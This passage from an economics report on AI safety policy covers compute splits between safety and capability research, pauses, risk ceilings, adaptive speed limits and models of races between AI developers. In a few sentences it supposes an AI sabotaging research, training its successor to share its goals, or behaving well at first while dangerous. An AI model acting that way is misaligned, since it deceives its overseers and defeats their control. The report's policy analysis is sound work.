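hazard rate = (state risk + transition risk × pace) × e^(−S)

When safety gets 5 percent of compute, S grows by 0.086 a month, so every eight months of work halves the danger that remains. With a safety share of s percent, the monthly gain is

0.086 × [½ + ½√(s/5)]

If the company gives safety all 25 percentage points it took from capability research, the safety share rises to 30 percent and the monthly gain rises by 72 percent. At full speed, knowledge reduces state risk at the last capability level to 21 percent of what it would be without any. The four extra months alone would reduce it to 15 percent, and adding the extra compute reduces it to 4 percent. Under Gan's equations, the probability of catastrophe over the whole period is about 29 percent instead of 75.

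The 0.086 rests on another judgment, the AI Futures Project's guess that a system of risk ceilings could lower the probability from 75 to about 40 percent while keeping the United States ahead of China. Gan assumes that a 12-month pause at the start would have the same effect and calculates how productive safety research must be for that to happen. The model therefore shows what follows if a year of safety research removes almost two thirds of the remaining danger, but it can't show whether safety research works.

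### What customers' compute can buy

A regulator in the model minimizes the probability of catastrophe within two limits. The first is a budget for the services customers lose. Gan values services at the square root of customers' compute multiplied by the quality of the models, and his main budget is 11.5 percent of the services customers would receive during the 18 months at full speed, or about two months' worth. The second limit is that no level of capability may arrive more than 12 months late, because the AI Futures Project thinks China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. The example with 30 percent for safety meets the deadline, but customers lose several times the budget because they wait longer for better models.

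If the shares stay constant over time and all the extra compute for safety comes from customers, the budget allows a safety share of 14.8 percent, and the customers' share falls from 45 to 35.2 percent. Nearly tripling the safety share raises the rate of learning by only 36 percent, but the probability of catastrophe still falls from 75 to 58 percent. The regulator gets a better result by scheduling the safety work earlier. In the best schedule Gan found that leaves capability research's share unchanged, safety starts with more than a third of all compute and returns to 5 percent by the halfway point in capability.

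| Policy | Probability of catastrophe, if 75% at full speed | If 25% at full speed | If 10% at full speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant safety share of 14.8% | 58% | 16% | 6.3% |
| Same budget, with most safety work early | 51% | 14% | 5.3% |

The front-loaded schedule cuts the cumulative hazard by about 49 percent in every column, so someone who rejects the 75 percent starting point can still use the 49 percent figure if they accept Gan's estimate of how well safety research works.

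Safety research protects more when it is done early, because a discovery reduces the danger in every month that follows, and most of the danger has passed by the last month. If development runs at full speed, three quarters of the hazard falls in the second half of capability development, so little is lost by doing safety research first. Customers also lose less when compute is diverted from them at the beginning, when the models are weaker and the company has fewer chips.

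Some of this advantage comes from the assumption in Gan's model that learning depends on the share of compute that safety receives, not the amount. Total compute grows eightfold over the 18 months, but researchers learn as much from a 10 percent share at the start as at the end. If learning instead grew with the square root of the amount of safety compute, the growth of compute would no longer favour early work, but the lasting protection it provides still would.

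Gan also assumes that safety researchers are no more productive with a strong model than with a weak one, even though capability research becomes ten times faster for the same compute. He calculates that raising safety's share over time relative to customers' could be best only if safety researchers' productivity rose more than 3.2-fold over the period. Anyone who expects AI to automate safety research well could reasonably expect a rise of that size. In that case, it may be better to leave more of the safety work for later, as the AI Futures Project's argument suggests.

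### Who should give up the compute

Slowing capability research gives safety researchers more time before each new level of capability, but it also exposes people to state risk for longer at each level. In the baseline, the benefit of the extra research time outweighs the harm from longer exposure. Moving a percentage point of compute to safety research reduces the cumulative hazard by 25 percent more if the compute comes from capability research than if it comes from customers.

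Taking compute from capability research may also hurt customers more. Each percentage point taken delays the finish by 0.11 months, or about three days. Customers then wait longer for better models and for capability research's compute, which in the model becomes available to them once development is complete. The delay does much more harm if customers can use all of that compute, which would raise their share from 45 to 95 percent, than if they have no use for more than 45 percent.

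The table shows how much cumulative hazard each source removes per unit of services that customers lose. Gan measures services in an index, so the numbers are meaningful only relative to each other.

| Customers' share after the finish | Compute taken from customers | Compute taken from capability research |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.084 | 0.062 |
| 45% | 0.084 | 0.111 |

Taking compute for safety research from customers is as good as taking it from capability research when customers' share after the finish is 63.5 percent. If the share is higher, additional safety compute should come from customers, and if it is lower, some should come from capability research too. With the main budget, also allowing cuts to capability research lowers the probability of catastrophe by less than one percentage point compared with the best schedule that takes compute only from customers.

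The threshold moves a great deal when the assumptions change:

| Changed assumption | Threshold | Cheaper source |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.5% | Customers if they can use the freed compute, otherwise capability research |
| Capability research starts with 65% of compute | 97.4% | Capability research |
| Capability research starts with 35% of compute | 46.6% | Customers |
| Pace responds weakly to compute (ε = 0.3) | 98.2% | Capability research |
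| Pace is proportional to compute (ε = 1) | 41.1% | Customers |
| Nine tenths of safety learning needs no dedicated compute | 116% | Capability research |
| Safety research is a tenth as productive | 38.2% | Customers |
| Service budget is three times as large | 106.5% | Capability research |
| Development takes 36 months at full speed | 60.9% | Same as with no change |

A threshold above 95 percent means taking compute from capability research does less harm than taking it from customers, however much compute customers could use. This happens when a cut to capability research causes little delay, either because the company already has a lot of compute there or because compute has little effect on the pace. It also happens when safety research gains little from extra compute but a lot from extra time. A larger budget has the same effect, since customers who have already lost most of their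 compute value the rest more. The probability of catastrophe at full speed doesn't affect the threshold.

The result also depends on how fast additional services lose value. If Gan replaces the square root with a fourth root, the threshold rises to 240 percent. Short-run studies of demand for language models suggest that services lose value even faster, which would favour taking the compute from capability research. Customers may adapt over longer periods, so he treats the curve as an assumption.

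Gan applies the rule to Anthropic's accounts. In the first half of 2026, at least 73 percent of the company's compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers. The threshold passes 95 percent once capability research takes more than 64 percent of compute, so he concludes that Anthropic should slow capability research to make room for more safety work. But the 73 percent includes free users, internal use and some safety work, so capability research's share could be below 64 percent. Gan also cites an estimate that OpenAI put about half of its compute spending into research and development in 2025, which is close to his baseline. At that level, the answer again depends on how much of the freed compute customers could use.

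### Choosing a split in advance

A regulator might have to fix the shares before anyone knows how well safety research works. Gan considers 13 possibilities. In some, safety research is less productive or its findings partly stop working on stronger models. In others, danger continues after development is complete, or safety research also advances capability. He then looks for the constant split with the smallest maximum regret across these possibilities. Regret is how much the probability of catastrophe under the chosen split exceeds the lowest probability the regulator could have reached by knowing which possibility was true.

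If customers can use all the freed compute, the best fixed split gives 50 percent to capability research, 14.5 percent to safety and 35.5 percent to customers. In the ten cases where safety research doesn't advance capability, this split's regret is practically zero, because the regulator has already decided how much service customers may lose and wants as much safety as that limit allows, whether the research is productive or not.

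A split with low regret can still leave a high risk of catastrophe. If safety research is a quarter as productive as in the baseline, the probability of catastrophe is 98 percent at full speed and 97 percent with the chosen split. No constant split that stays within the limit on customers' sacrifice would do much better. Gan's model takes that limit as given. The productivity of safety research would matter far more to a regulator who was still deciding where to set it.

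The remaining three cases include capability spillovers. Gan assumes that each unit of safety compute advances capability as much as a fifth of a unit of capability research. With the same split of compute, this spillover speeds up progress by about 2 percent and raises the baseline probability of catastrophe only from 58.1 to 58.7 percent, but the maximum regret rises to 5.9 percentage points. Because better models reach customers sooner, safety work sacrifices fewer services, and a regulator who knew this could justify much more of it. For example, the regulator could raise the safety share from 14.5 to 16.9 percent by taking compute from capability research and still keep development on its original schedule.

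### Telling safety research from capability research

That regulator would need to know the size of the spillover, which the AI Futures Project expects to be very difficult. Companies know more about their research than regulators do, and most research will probably advance both safety and capability. Anthropic's own figure of 6 percent relies on best-effort labels. A company that starts with Gan's split of 50 percent for capability research, 5 percent for safety research and 45 percent for customers could relabel a fifth of its capability research as safety. It would then report a safety share of 15 percent, about what his constant split requires, without making anyone safer.

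Spillovers from safety research also weaken a limit on capability research. The AI Futures Project proposes giving capability research only 5 percent of compute, which would delay the finish by about 15 months under Gan's pace equation. But the project assumes that the 25 percent it gives to safety research would advance capability as much as another 5 percent for capability research, which would shorten the delay to about ten months.

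The project's solution is to make companies publish the code and results of the safety research that counts towards the minimum. A company that used this compute for capability research would pay for all of it but share the benefit with its competitors. Auditors would mainly have to check that the work had been published, which is easier than judging its purpose. However, any capability advances in the published work would spread to everyone, including developers in other countries.

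Publication could also make the safety research less useful. Companies would be reluctant to test their most advanced models and methods if publication would reveal how they worked, so researchers might study systems unlike the dangerous ones. The AI Futures Project would exempt some material from publication, such as code that reveals a model's architecture. It would also start with a minimum of around 5 percent, which would be tolerable even if companies used all of it for capabilities. It would raise the minimum to about 25 percent only after the rules seemed to be producing safety research without too much capability progress.

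## Decision rules when the danger and the value of research are unknown

Regulators and developers have to decide on pauses, budgets and compute shares without knowing how dangerous AI is or how well safety research works. Sometimes they can postpone an irreversible choice until they know more. The benefit of doing so is called option value, and a small example shows how large it can be.

### The value of waiting to find out

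Suppose, with invented numbers, that a successful deployment is worth 100, a catastrophe is worth −300, and not deploying is worth 0. Deploying is then worthwhile if the risk of catastrophe is below 25 percent. Suppose also that the risk is equally likely to be 2 percent, which gives deployment an expected value of 92, or 40 percent, which gives it an expected value of −60.

- **Deploy now.** The average risk is 21 percent, so deployment is worth 79 − 63 = 16.
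- **Wait a year and learn the risk.** Half the time we deploy and gain 92, and otherwise we hold back and get 0. The average is 46, and if a year's delay costs 5 percent of the value, about 44 remains.
- **Wait a year and learn nothing.** We face the same gamble a year later, when it is worth about 15.

Waiting is useful only because it might let us avoid a bad deployment. That possibility is so valuable here that waiting would be worthwhile even with only a 3 percent chance of learning whether the deployment would be bad.

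Waiting isn't always best, even when we would learn a lot. If the risk were either 2 or 20 percent, we would deploy in both cases, so finding out which it was wouldn't change our decision, and we would lose 5 percent by waiting. Deploying immediately would also be better than waiting a year for certainty if the chance that the risk is 40 percent were below about 7 percent.

The news also has to reach someone who can act on it. If a regulator who discovered the 40 percent risk had only an even chance of stopping deployment, waiting would be worth about 29 instead of 44. That loss is one reason to prepare early. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, recommend that governments avoid overregulating AI in the short term while building the ability to regulate it competently if the need becomes clear. They argue that some policies of this kind reduce risk without meaningfully slowing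 innovation.

### Learning by waiting and learning by doing

In the example, people learn more about the AI without deploying it. Economists disagree about whether that is realistic, and their views on this largely determine how fast they want society to adopt AI.

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2023) model a technology that raises productivity in many sectors but might also do serious damage. Society learns about the danger over time. They find that adoption should start slowly and then speed up, because a sector that has switched may be unable to switch back. Companies adopt too quickly when they bear only part of the damage. A rule that treats all sectors alike helps but generally isn't enough to correct this.

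*Regulating Transformative Technologies* also finds that faster improvement in a technology can be a reason to adopt it more slowly. This holds when the possible damage is proportional to the technology's productivity and, the published version adds, when that damage is large. A more powerful technology then does more harm if it turns out to be dangerous and people can't abandon it.

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, makes the opposite assumption, that harms come to light only when people use AI. In his model, full adoption brings a benefit b in each of two periods, the second of which society weights by δ. With probability μ, AI is harmful and also does damage d, which is larger than b. The more widely people use a harmful AI in the first period, the more likely they are to notice the harm, and full adoption reveals it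 for certain.

If adoption is reversible, society can try AI and drop it if it proves harmful. The trial is worth b − μd in the first period. In the second, society keeps the benefit only if AI was harmless, which adds δ(1 − μ)b. Full adoption is therefore worthwhile when

μ < (1 + δ)b / (d + δb)

With a benefit of 100, damage of 400 and a discount factor (δ) of 0.95, society should adopt AI if the chance that it is harmful is below 39 percent. Without the prospect of learning, the limit would be 25 percent. Between these limits, society expects to lose from AI in the first period but adopts it anyway for the information.

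The table compares this with a case in which learning needs only time, and harm has a 90 percent chance of coming to light during the first period whether or not anyone uses AI.

| | People learn only from use | People learn only from time |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption is reversible | Adopt fully below 39% | Adopt fully below 25%, otherwise wait |
| Adoption is irreversible | Adopt fully below 15%, partly up to 29% | Adopt fully below 15%, otherwise wait |

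These limits follow from Gans's payoffs. His January 2024 draft gives 64 percent where the table has 39, apparently because of a wrong sign. It also gives 33 percent where the table has 29, because he doesn't check in the proof whether partial adoption is better than none.

The two accounts differ on whether people have to use a technology to learn how dangerous it is. If they do, society learns nothing by waiting and can only find out through a trial. But if the evidence would arrive without use, a trial exposes people to harm for information they would have received anyway. Reversibility also matters, since even Gans recommends only partial adoption over a range of risks when adoption can't be undone.

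Each account fits some dangers of AI. Misinformation and cyberattacks appear once systems are in use, at a scale that societies survive, so Gans's argument is strong there. He mainly has such harms in mind and points out that fears of catastrophe concern much more general systems than the ones he models. Extinction is different because nobody would be left to learn from it. A trial could still reveal smaller warning signs, but his formula assumes that society survives the trial and can undo it. A trial could also mislead if a dangerous system behaved well at first.

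Gans's policy advice depends on which kind of learning applies. If society speeds up adoption, it should also prepare to limit harms as they emerge. If it delays adoption, it has to make sure that someone does the research that the delay is meant to allow.

### A speed limit that adjusts

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models both kinds of learning. A company decides at each date how far to scale up a technology and cannot scale it back down. Scaling up and waiting can each reveal whether the technology is good or bad, and some side effects appear only after the company has scaled up and enough time has passed. The company knows at least as much as the regulator but cares relatively more about the gains than society does.

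The proposed solution is an adaptive speed limit, which caps the scale of the technology at each date and moves the cap as the regulator learns. The regulator sets the cap at the scale it would choose if it controlled the technology itself and had only its own information. The company may go slower than this limit but not faster.

The speed limit guarantees that, even in the worst case, society does at least as well on average as it would if the regulator were in charge. This holds whatever the company privately knows and however much it favours the gains, within the range the model allows. No other rule can guarantee more, because the company might know nothing that the regulator doesn't. If the company knows more and chooses to go slower, society benefits, because news bad enough to worry a company biased towards speed should also concern society.

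In the earlier example, if the company counts only a third of the harm from a catastrophe, deploying now is worth 58 to it and waiting a year is worth 55. Waiting is worth less because the company would deploy even if it learned that the risk was 40 percent. If the regulator expects to learn the true risk within a year, it sets the cap at zero for that year and lifts it only if the risk is 2 percent. Society then gets 44, instead of the 16 it would get if the company deployed now.

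If the regulator expects to learn nothing, its own best choice is to deploy at once. The speed limit then permits immediate deployment and guarantees only 16. "Worst case" refers to the company's knowledge and motives, and doesn't mean that society is safe if AI turns out to be dangerous. The regulator still needs a sensible initial estimate of the danger, and the guarantee is limited by the information the regulator can expect to obtain.

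Koh and Sanguanmoo also show that, if the technology has a finite number of levels, then among rules with this guarantee, only the speed limit is one a regulator would never have reason to abandon partway. This matters because a company that expects a rule to change may act strategically to influence the change. Their earlier *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024) considers only learning by doing and finds that some other rules can do extremely badly if companies learn in the least favourable way.

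The same method works if researchers can also make a dangerous technology safe over time. The regulator then plans for the expected progress, and the best speed limit depends on how productive safety research is.

### Four ways to pace AI companies

The AI Futures Project offers four more concrete options for the US government. It would start with the simplest and move towards better options that are harder to carry out, using either compute minimums or a lag on research models, but not both.

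| Option | Example | What auditors have to check | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary pause | All compute serves outside customers | That no compute trains or improves models | Companies can stockpile training data, and engineers can still make existing models more efficient |
| Compute minimums | 70% for customers, 25% for published safety research | What each company uses its compute for | Most of the extra time comes while AI is less capable |
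| Lag on research models | AI research may use only models at least nine months old | Which uses of AI count as AI research | Exemptions for safety research would create loopholes |
| Cap on risk | At most a 1% existential risk per company per month | The risk itself | The estimates are subjective |

The lag is attractive because it postpones the point at which an AI could sabotage research or train its successor to share its goals, and because it probably gets new models to the public before companies use them to build the next generation. It also slows development most when AI is speeding up research the most. People who doubt that AI will accelerate its own development therefore have less reason to object, since they would expect the lag to cause little delay.

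The AI Futures Project thinks a cap on risk would be best if governments could run it well. Independent assessors with the same access as employees would forecast each company's risk, and the government would use a weighted average of their forecasts. A company could keep advancing as long as it showed that doing so was safe, which would give it a reason to adopt safer methods or withdraw a model that misbehaved. But it would also have a reason to pressure the assessors, and little reason to fund alignment research that helps only in the long run. A hostile government could also use the assessors' subjective judgments to punish a company it disliked.

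The 1 percent figure comes from the AI Futures Project's guess that risk ceilings could hold the probability of catastrophe to about 40 percent. Three companies, each running a 1 percent risk per month, would reach that total in about 17 months. If development took 30 months, the same cap would allow a total of 59 percent, so a monthly limit does little to limit the total risk unless something also limits how long the danger lasts.

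### Promising both safety and speed

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan asks whether a government can promise both a ceiling on monthly risk and a deadline for development, and keep both promises. The deadline is the 12-month limit on delay from his work on dividing compute. The ceiling is 1.6 percent a month for each of three companies, or a combined hazard rate of 0.0492 a month.

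Without any safety knowledge, operating the final model would carry a hazard rate of 2.82 a month. That is about 57 times the ceiling, so safety research has to halve the danger about 5.8 times:

ln(57)/ln(2) ≈ 5.8

If research is as productive as Gan's scenario assumes and gets all the compute, each halving takes 2.9 months. The work therefore takes at least 17.2 months. Development takes 18 months at full speed and the deadline allows 12 more, so 30 months are available.

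The minimum time is inversely proportional to research productivity, so it rises from 17.2 months to the 30-month deadline when productivity falls to 17.2/30, or 57 percent, of the assumed level. If productivity is lower than that, any schedule slow enough to stay under the ceiling will miss the deadline.

The 17.2 months leave no compute for building the model, so having enough time in principle doesn't guarantee success. In Gan's proposed schedule, the company first puts all its compute into safety research for 12 months. Its total compute quadruples in that time, so it can then do the normal 18 months of development with an eighth of its compute instead of half, and the rest still goes to safety. The company can keep both promises on this schedule if productivity is at least 69 percent of the assumed level. Between 57 and 69 percent, Gan's results don't show whether any schedule works.

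At 69 percent productivity, the schedule lowers the probability of catastrophe to 8 percent. Customers get nothing for 30 months and lose 13 percent of the value of their services over five years. If research is as productive as the scenario assumes, a schedule with 7.5 months of pure safety research also lowers the probability to 8 percent, and customers lose only 4.1 percent. Good evidence that safety research works would therefore greatly reduce how much customers lose under the promises.

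A company might instead slow down only when it reaches the ceiling. This does much worse because the company starts most of its additional safety work late. The table compares this approach with the other options when each delays development by at most 12 months. It shows the change in the probability of catastrophe, in percentage points, relative to 75 percent at full speed.

| Rule | Gan's scenario | Research a quarter as productive | Research grows more productive with compute |
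|---|---|---|---|
| Compute minimums | −59 | −15 | −71 |
| Pause, with the freed compute going to safety | −55 | −21 | −68 |
| Pause, with all compute going to customers | −12 | −6 | −17 |
| Slowing down at the risk ceiling | −11 | +25 | −74 |
| Lag on research models | −7 | +12 | −36 |

Gan adjusts the AI Futures Project's examples to make the delays equal. His compute minimums leave 7.7 percent of compute for capability research, and the lag in his main scenario is 21 months.

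A ceiling can raise total risk when research is weak, because the company spends many more months with a dangerous system. The lag has a similar problem because it adds most of its time near the end. Compute minimums have less of this problem, but they would still raise the probability of catastrophe by about 5 percentage points if safety research achieved nothing. Slowing down at the ceiling becomes the best rule in the table when research grows more productive with compute, because late research then achieves the most.

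Under Gan's main assumptions, the best time to pause is also at the start. A 12-month pause at that point, with extra safety research, leaves a 15 percent risk. Waiting until the ninth month is better only if, as AI advances, safety research becomes three times as productive and half of what researchers learned on early models stops working on later ones. Even then, the later pause leaves a 27 percent risk, compared with 30 percent for pausing at the start.

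These percentages come from the same assumed inputs as Gan's results on dividing compute, not from measurements. The 57 and 69 percent limits stay the same whether the risk at full speed is 25, 10 or 5 percent, but only because he tightens the ceiling to match. Both limits are also relative to an assumed level of productivity that nobody has measured, so a regulator can't yet tell whether we are above or below them.

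### Cost-benefit tests and fixed limits

There are two main ways to justify the level of a risk ceiling. One is the cost-benefit test that governments already apply to safety spending. The other is a fixed limit, which forbids any risk above a certain level, whatever the gains.

Many industries use fixed limits on risk. In Britain, a nuclear plant is unacceptable if it gives a member of the public more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of death per year, and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Between those levels, companies in many industries must make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable", which means reducing it until the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. This combines a fixed limit with a cost-benefit test that favours safety, though critics call it vague and say it can stifle innovation.

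*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) proposes that AI companies and regulators define similar limits. A company that sets its limit in advance will find it harder to decide later that whatever risk it has found is acceptable. Limits in common units, such as expected deaths, also help it spend consistently on different dangers. A company can still rewrite its own limit, so Koessler and colleagues think regulators have the most legitimacy to set one.

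A cost-benefit test and a fixed limit on risk can disagree sharply. If a life is valued at $14.2 million, a 1 in 10,000 annual risk of death costs each person exposed the equivalent of $1,420 a year. A cost-benefit test would permit a product that carried this risk but brought them more than $1,420 a year in benefits, and would reject a much safer product that brought them none. A fixed limit would reject the first product and permit the second. It could even forbid an AI system that would protect people from a greater danger.

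Every fixed limit also implies a judgment about harms and benefits. In the example that opened this section, a 1 percent limit would rule out the system with a 2 percent risk and give up a gain of 92. A cost-benefit test would set the same limit only if we considered a catastrophe 99 times as bad as success is good. That is a reasonable view of extinction, but readers who are given only the 1 percent figure can't see that the limit depends on it.

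Most regulators seem to copy their limits from other industries. For an accident that kills 1,000 people, they accept yearly probabilities ranging from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion. Koessler and colleagues think AI may need a systematic cost-benefit analysis because its benefits may be unlike those of any other industry. One method, used in the shipping industry, takes the ratio of benefits to deaths from aviation and measures benefits by company revenue. For AI, revenue would miss much of the value of scientific discoveries.

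A risk ceiling copied from nuclear power, 1 in 10,000 a year, would require at least 54 months of safety research in Gan's scenario, even with all compute devoted to it, and only 30 months are available. If the risk at full speed were 10 percent instead of 75, the ceiling would still require about 43 months. The AI Futures Project's own example, 1 percent a month, is far looser. US aviation rules allow at most a 1 in a billion chance of a catastrophic failure per flight-hour, and the project's example allows about 14,000 times that chance per hour for a far worse event.

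A limit also needs a precise scope. US regulators once limited the risk from a rocket launch to 30 in a million for each of three dangers, then replaced these limits with a single one of 100 in a million for all three. Quoting only one of the original figures would have made the rule look three times as strict. For AI, a regulator has to decide whether to count all the risk or only what a new system adds. If companies may subtract the risk their competitors are expected to create, each can justify acting recklessly on the grounds that the others do too.

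The rules in this section require different knowledge and fail in different ways:

| Rule | What the decision-maker needs to know | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Cost-benefit test | The risk, and the value of success and catastrophe | A modest error in any of them can reverse the answer |
| Fixed risk limit | The risk | It can forbid a system that makes people safer overall, or rest on an estimate that is too low |
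| Adaptive speed limit | The initial risk, the values at stake and what the regulator will learn | It gives little protection if the regulator learns little |
| Compute minimums | How companies use their compute | Development slows as planned, but safety research may achieve too little |
| Capability threshold | What a model can do, and which abilities are dangerous | It can miss a danger nobody thought to test for |

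### Whether anyone can measure the risk

Nobody can yet estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe well enough to apply a strict version of either test. The median estimate in surveys of AI researchers is 5 to 10 percent, the forecasting group Samotsvety puts the chance of an AI takeover by 2100 at 25 percent, and the AI Futures Project's estimate is 75 percent. These estimates cover different events and periods, but that probably doesn't explain the whole gap. The survey figures would pass the 25 percent test in our example, while the AI Futures Project's would fail it by a wide margin.

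We can't determine the risk from experience. To be 95 percent confident that a company's risk of causing a catastrophe is below 1 percent a month, we would have to watch it operate for about 300 months, or 25 years, without one. The company would have replaced its models many times by then.

Assessors can instead divide a catastrophe into steps and estimate each one. Koessler and colleagues give the example of a biological attack, where separate experts could judge how much AI helps with forming the idea and with acquiring, multiplying, preparing and releasing the agent. This makes it harder for one person to produce a convenient answer, but errors in the estimates multiply. If all five estimates are half as high as they should be, the final probability is too low by a factor of 32.

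Averaging several assessors' estimates gives whoever chooses the assessors a lot of influence over the result. If three assessors put a company's risk at 0.1, 1 and 10 percent a month, the average is 3.7 percent and the company exceeds a 1 percent limit. If the government replaces the most pessimistic assessor with another who says 1 percent, the average falls to 0.7 percent and the company meets the limit.

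Poor estimates do less harm when the decision isn't close. A cheap safety project can pass a cost-benefit test even if the most optimistic forecasters are right about the danger, as long as the project works. The decision whether to deploy a system that might end civilization is much more sensitive to the estimates, because some plausible ones would justify deployment and others would not.

Koessler and colleagues want risk estimates to inform decisions without determining them. They propose that companies choose an acceptable level of risk, work out which abilities would push a model past it, and rely mainly on tests for those abilities. A company whose risk estimate exceeds the limit could also have to notify its board or regulator, or bring in outside testers, even though the estimate is too uncertain to justify an automatic ban. Companies and regulators would collect data on near misses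 and small accidents to improve later estimates.

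## How competition between developers changes the calculation

Until someone imposes a risk ceiling or a speed limit, each AI company sets its own pace while watching its rivals. It bears only part of the harm from a catastrophe but all the losses from its own caution, because rivals can win its customers while it waits.

### Two companies and one prize

Suppose, with invented numbers, that two companies compete for a prize worth 100. If both move at the same pace, each has an even chance of winning. If only one goes fast, its chance rises to 80 percent. Each company that goes fast adds 10 percentage points to the probability of a catastrophe, in which each would lose 200.

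| | B is careful | B goes fast |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | A gets 50, B gets 50 | A gets 0, B gets 60 |
| **A goes fast** | A gets 60, B gets 0 | A gets 10, B gets 10 |

Whatever B does, A gains 30 in expected winnings by going fast and loses only 20 through the added risk. B faces the same choice, so both go fast and each ends up with 10 instead of the 50 they would get if both were careful. Someone who owned both companies would make them careful, because going fast only shifts the prize from one to the other, while each company that does so lowers their combined total by 40. The table leaves out outsiders, who would also lose from a catastrophe but would gain if AI's benefits arrived sooner.

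If each company lost more than 300 in a catastrophe, both would be careful without any agreement. Just below that level, they race even though racing leaves both worse off than if there were no contest. At a loss of 280, racing is worth −6 to each company, but slowing down while the other races is worth −8.

### Winning by cutting safety

Formal work on AI races starts with *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013 technical report; journal version 2016). In its model, n teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and μ, and each chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest value of capability minus s wins. Its project succeeds with probability s and otherwise ends in disaster.

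Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between teams. At e = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount, ε, raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing to an equally safe rival is worth es, so the gain is εes/μ. The cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster if the team wins, which happens one time in n. In equilibrium the gain equals the cost:

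es/μ = 1/n, which gives s = μ/(en)

If the formula gives more than 1, the teams choose complete safety. With μ and e both at 1, the risk of disaster is 50 percent with two teams and 80 percent with five. More enmity (a higher e) also increases the risk, while a higher μ reduces it, because cutting safety then does less to help a team win.

The table applies their formulas to three levels of knowledge:

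| Race | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1, μ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, e = 1, μ = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5, μ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Two teams, e = 1, μ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

In every row of the table, the danger is greater when teams know more about their own and their rivals' capabilities. A team that knows it is weak takes risks to compensate, and a leader that sees a rival close behind cuts back on safety to stay ahead.

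These results depend on the assumption that each team chooses its safety level only once. A team cannot slow down in response to a rival slowing down, so information only helps teams judge how much risk they need to take to win.

### The number of companies and their resources

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that when more companies share a fixed pool of resources, they put more of it into speed and less into safety. AI then arrives sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic.

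When the number of companies exceeds a critical level, they keep racing even though reaching the goal has a negative expected value for them. In a UChicago Harris article (2026), the economist Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hit a company whether or not it took part, so it might as well take part and hope to win. This reasoning holds only if the reward for being first is enormous and a company can't escape the danger by dropping out.

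Additional resources always bring AI sooner. If there are fewer companies than the critical number, they can also make AI safer, because each company can do more safety work alongside its capability research, but above that number they make it more dangerous. A limit on computing power could therefore backfire if only a few companies remained. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that are left. In the model, a cautious public project that gives private companies a reason to be more careful also has some merit.

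*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a more extreme race. In its "suicide region", companies deploy as fast as they can even though they expect to lose by doing so, and the size of the catastrophe doesn't affect their decision. This follows if whoever comes second is doomed anyway, because a company then expects the same catastrophic loss whatever it does. The conclusion is much weaker if slowing down would lower the total risk, as it does in the payoff table above. The paper also finds that well-designed private liability can deter unsafe deployment by making a company pay for more of the harm it causes.

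### When companies slow down without a government

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change their development speed at any time and respond to each other's progress. Safety advances at a fixed rate, g, measured as a fraction of the firms' maximum speed. There is no danger unless the leading firm's capability exceeds the safety level, in which case both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

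Let α be the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profits at full speed, and β the rate at which its rival's progress lowers them. If both firms slow to the pace of safety, which is a fraction g of full speed, each gives up profit growth of (1 − g)(α − β). A firm that slows down alone gives up (1 − g)α, because its rival's progress hurts it as much as before. Whether the firms race depends on how the hazard compares with these two costs. In the example, α is 10 percent a year, β is 6 percent and g is one half, and the hazard is the same everywhere above the safety level.

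| Hazard rate | In the example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Below 2% a year | Racing is stable, and permanent pacing is not |
| Between the two costs | 2% to 5% a year | Both racing and pacing are stable |
| Above (1 − g)α | Above 5% a year | Pacing is stable, and constant racing is not |

Greater danger therefore favours restraint here, unlike in the suicide region. Faster safety progress also favours restraint. If safety advanced at 80 percent of the firms' maximum speed, the cutoffs would fall to 0.8 and 2 percent a year.

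In the middle range, the outcome depends on what each company expects the other to do. Suppose the payoff table changes so that the first company to go fast adds 20 percentage points of risk and the second adds only 5, while a catastrophe still reduces each company's payoff by 200. A company that goes fast alone gets 40, which is less than the 50 it gets if both are careful. But if its rival is going fast, it gets 0 by going fast too and −20 by staying careful. Once both are going fast, either would lose by slowing down alone, although both would gain by slowing down together.

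Experiments with people also suggest that a rival's behaviour matters. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier two-player study in which unsafe development was faster but meant the winner could lose everything. Raising the maximum risk of that loss from 60 to 90 percent made no clear difference to how people played. Exploratory analyses linked unsafe choices to the rival's previous move, whether the player was ahead or behind, and the player's own first move. We can learn little about AI companies from a laboratory game, but these results are some evidence that the way a race begins can affect how it continues.

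Under the pacing strategy in Fudenberg and Koh's model, the firm that is behind keeps racing until it catches up, while the leader may have to pause and give up its lead. If the leader is already too far above the safety level, it is better off continuing to race, because a pause would be long and its existing systems would stay dangerous throughout. An agreement to slow down may therefore be possible only early in a race.

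Secrecy makes pacing harder to sustain because a firm can race internally and build a lead before its rival notices. In the example, with a discount rate of 8 percent and a hazard of 2.1 percent a year, firms can sustain pacing only if they can hide their progress for no more than about seven months. At a hazard of 3 percent, they can sustain it even if progress stays hidden for up to about six years. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the companies could help rivals learn of progress sooner. Armstrong and colleagues found that information makes races more dangerous, but in a model where teams could not respond to what they later learned about a rival.

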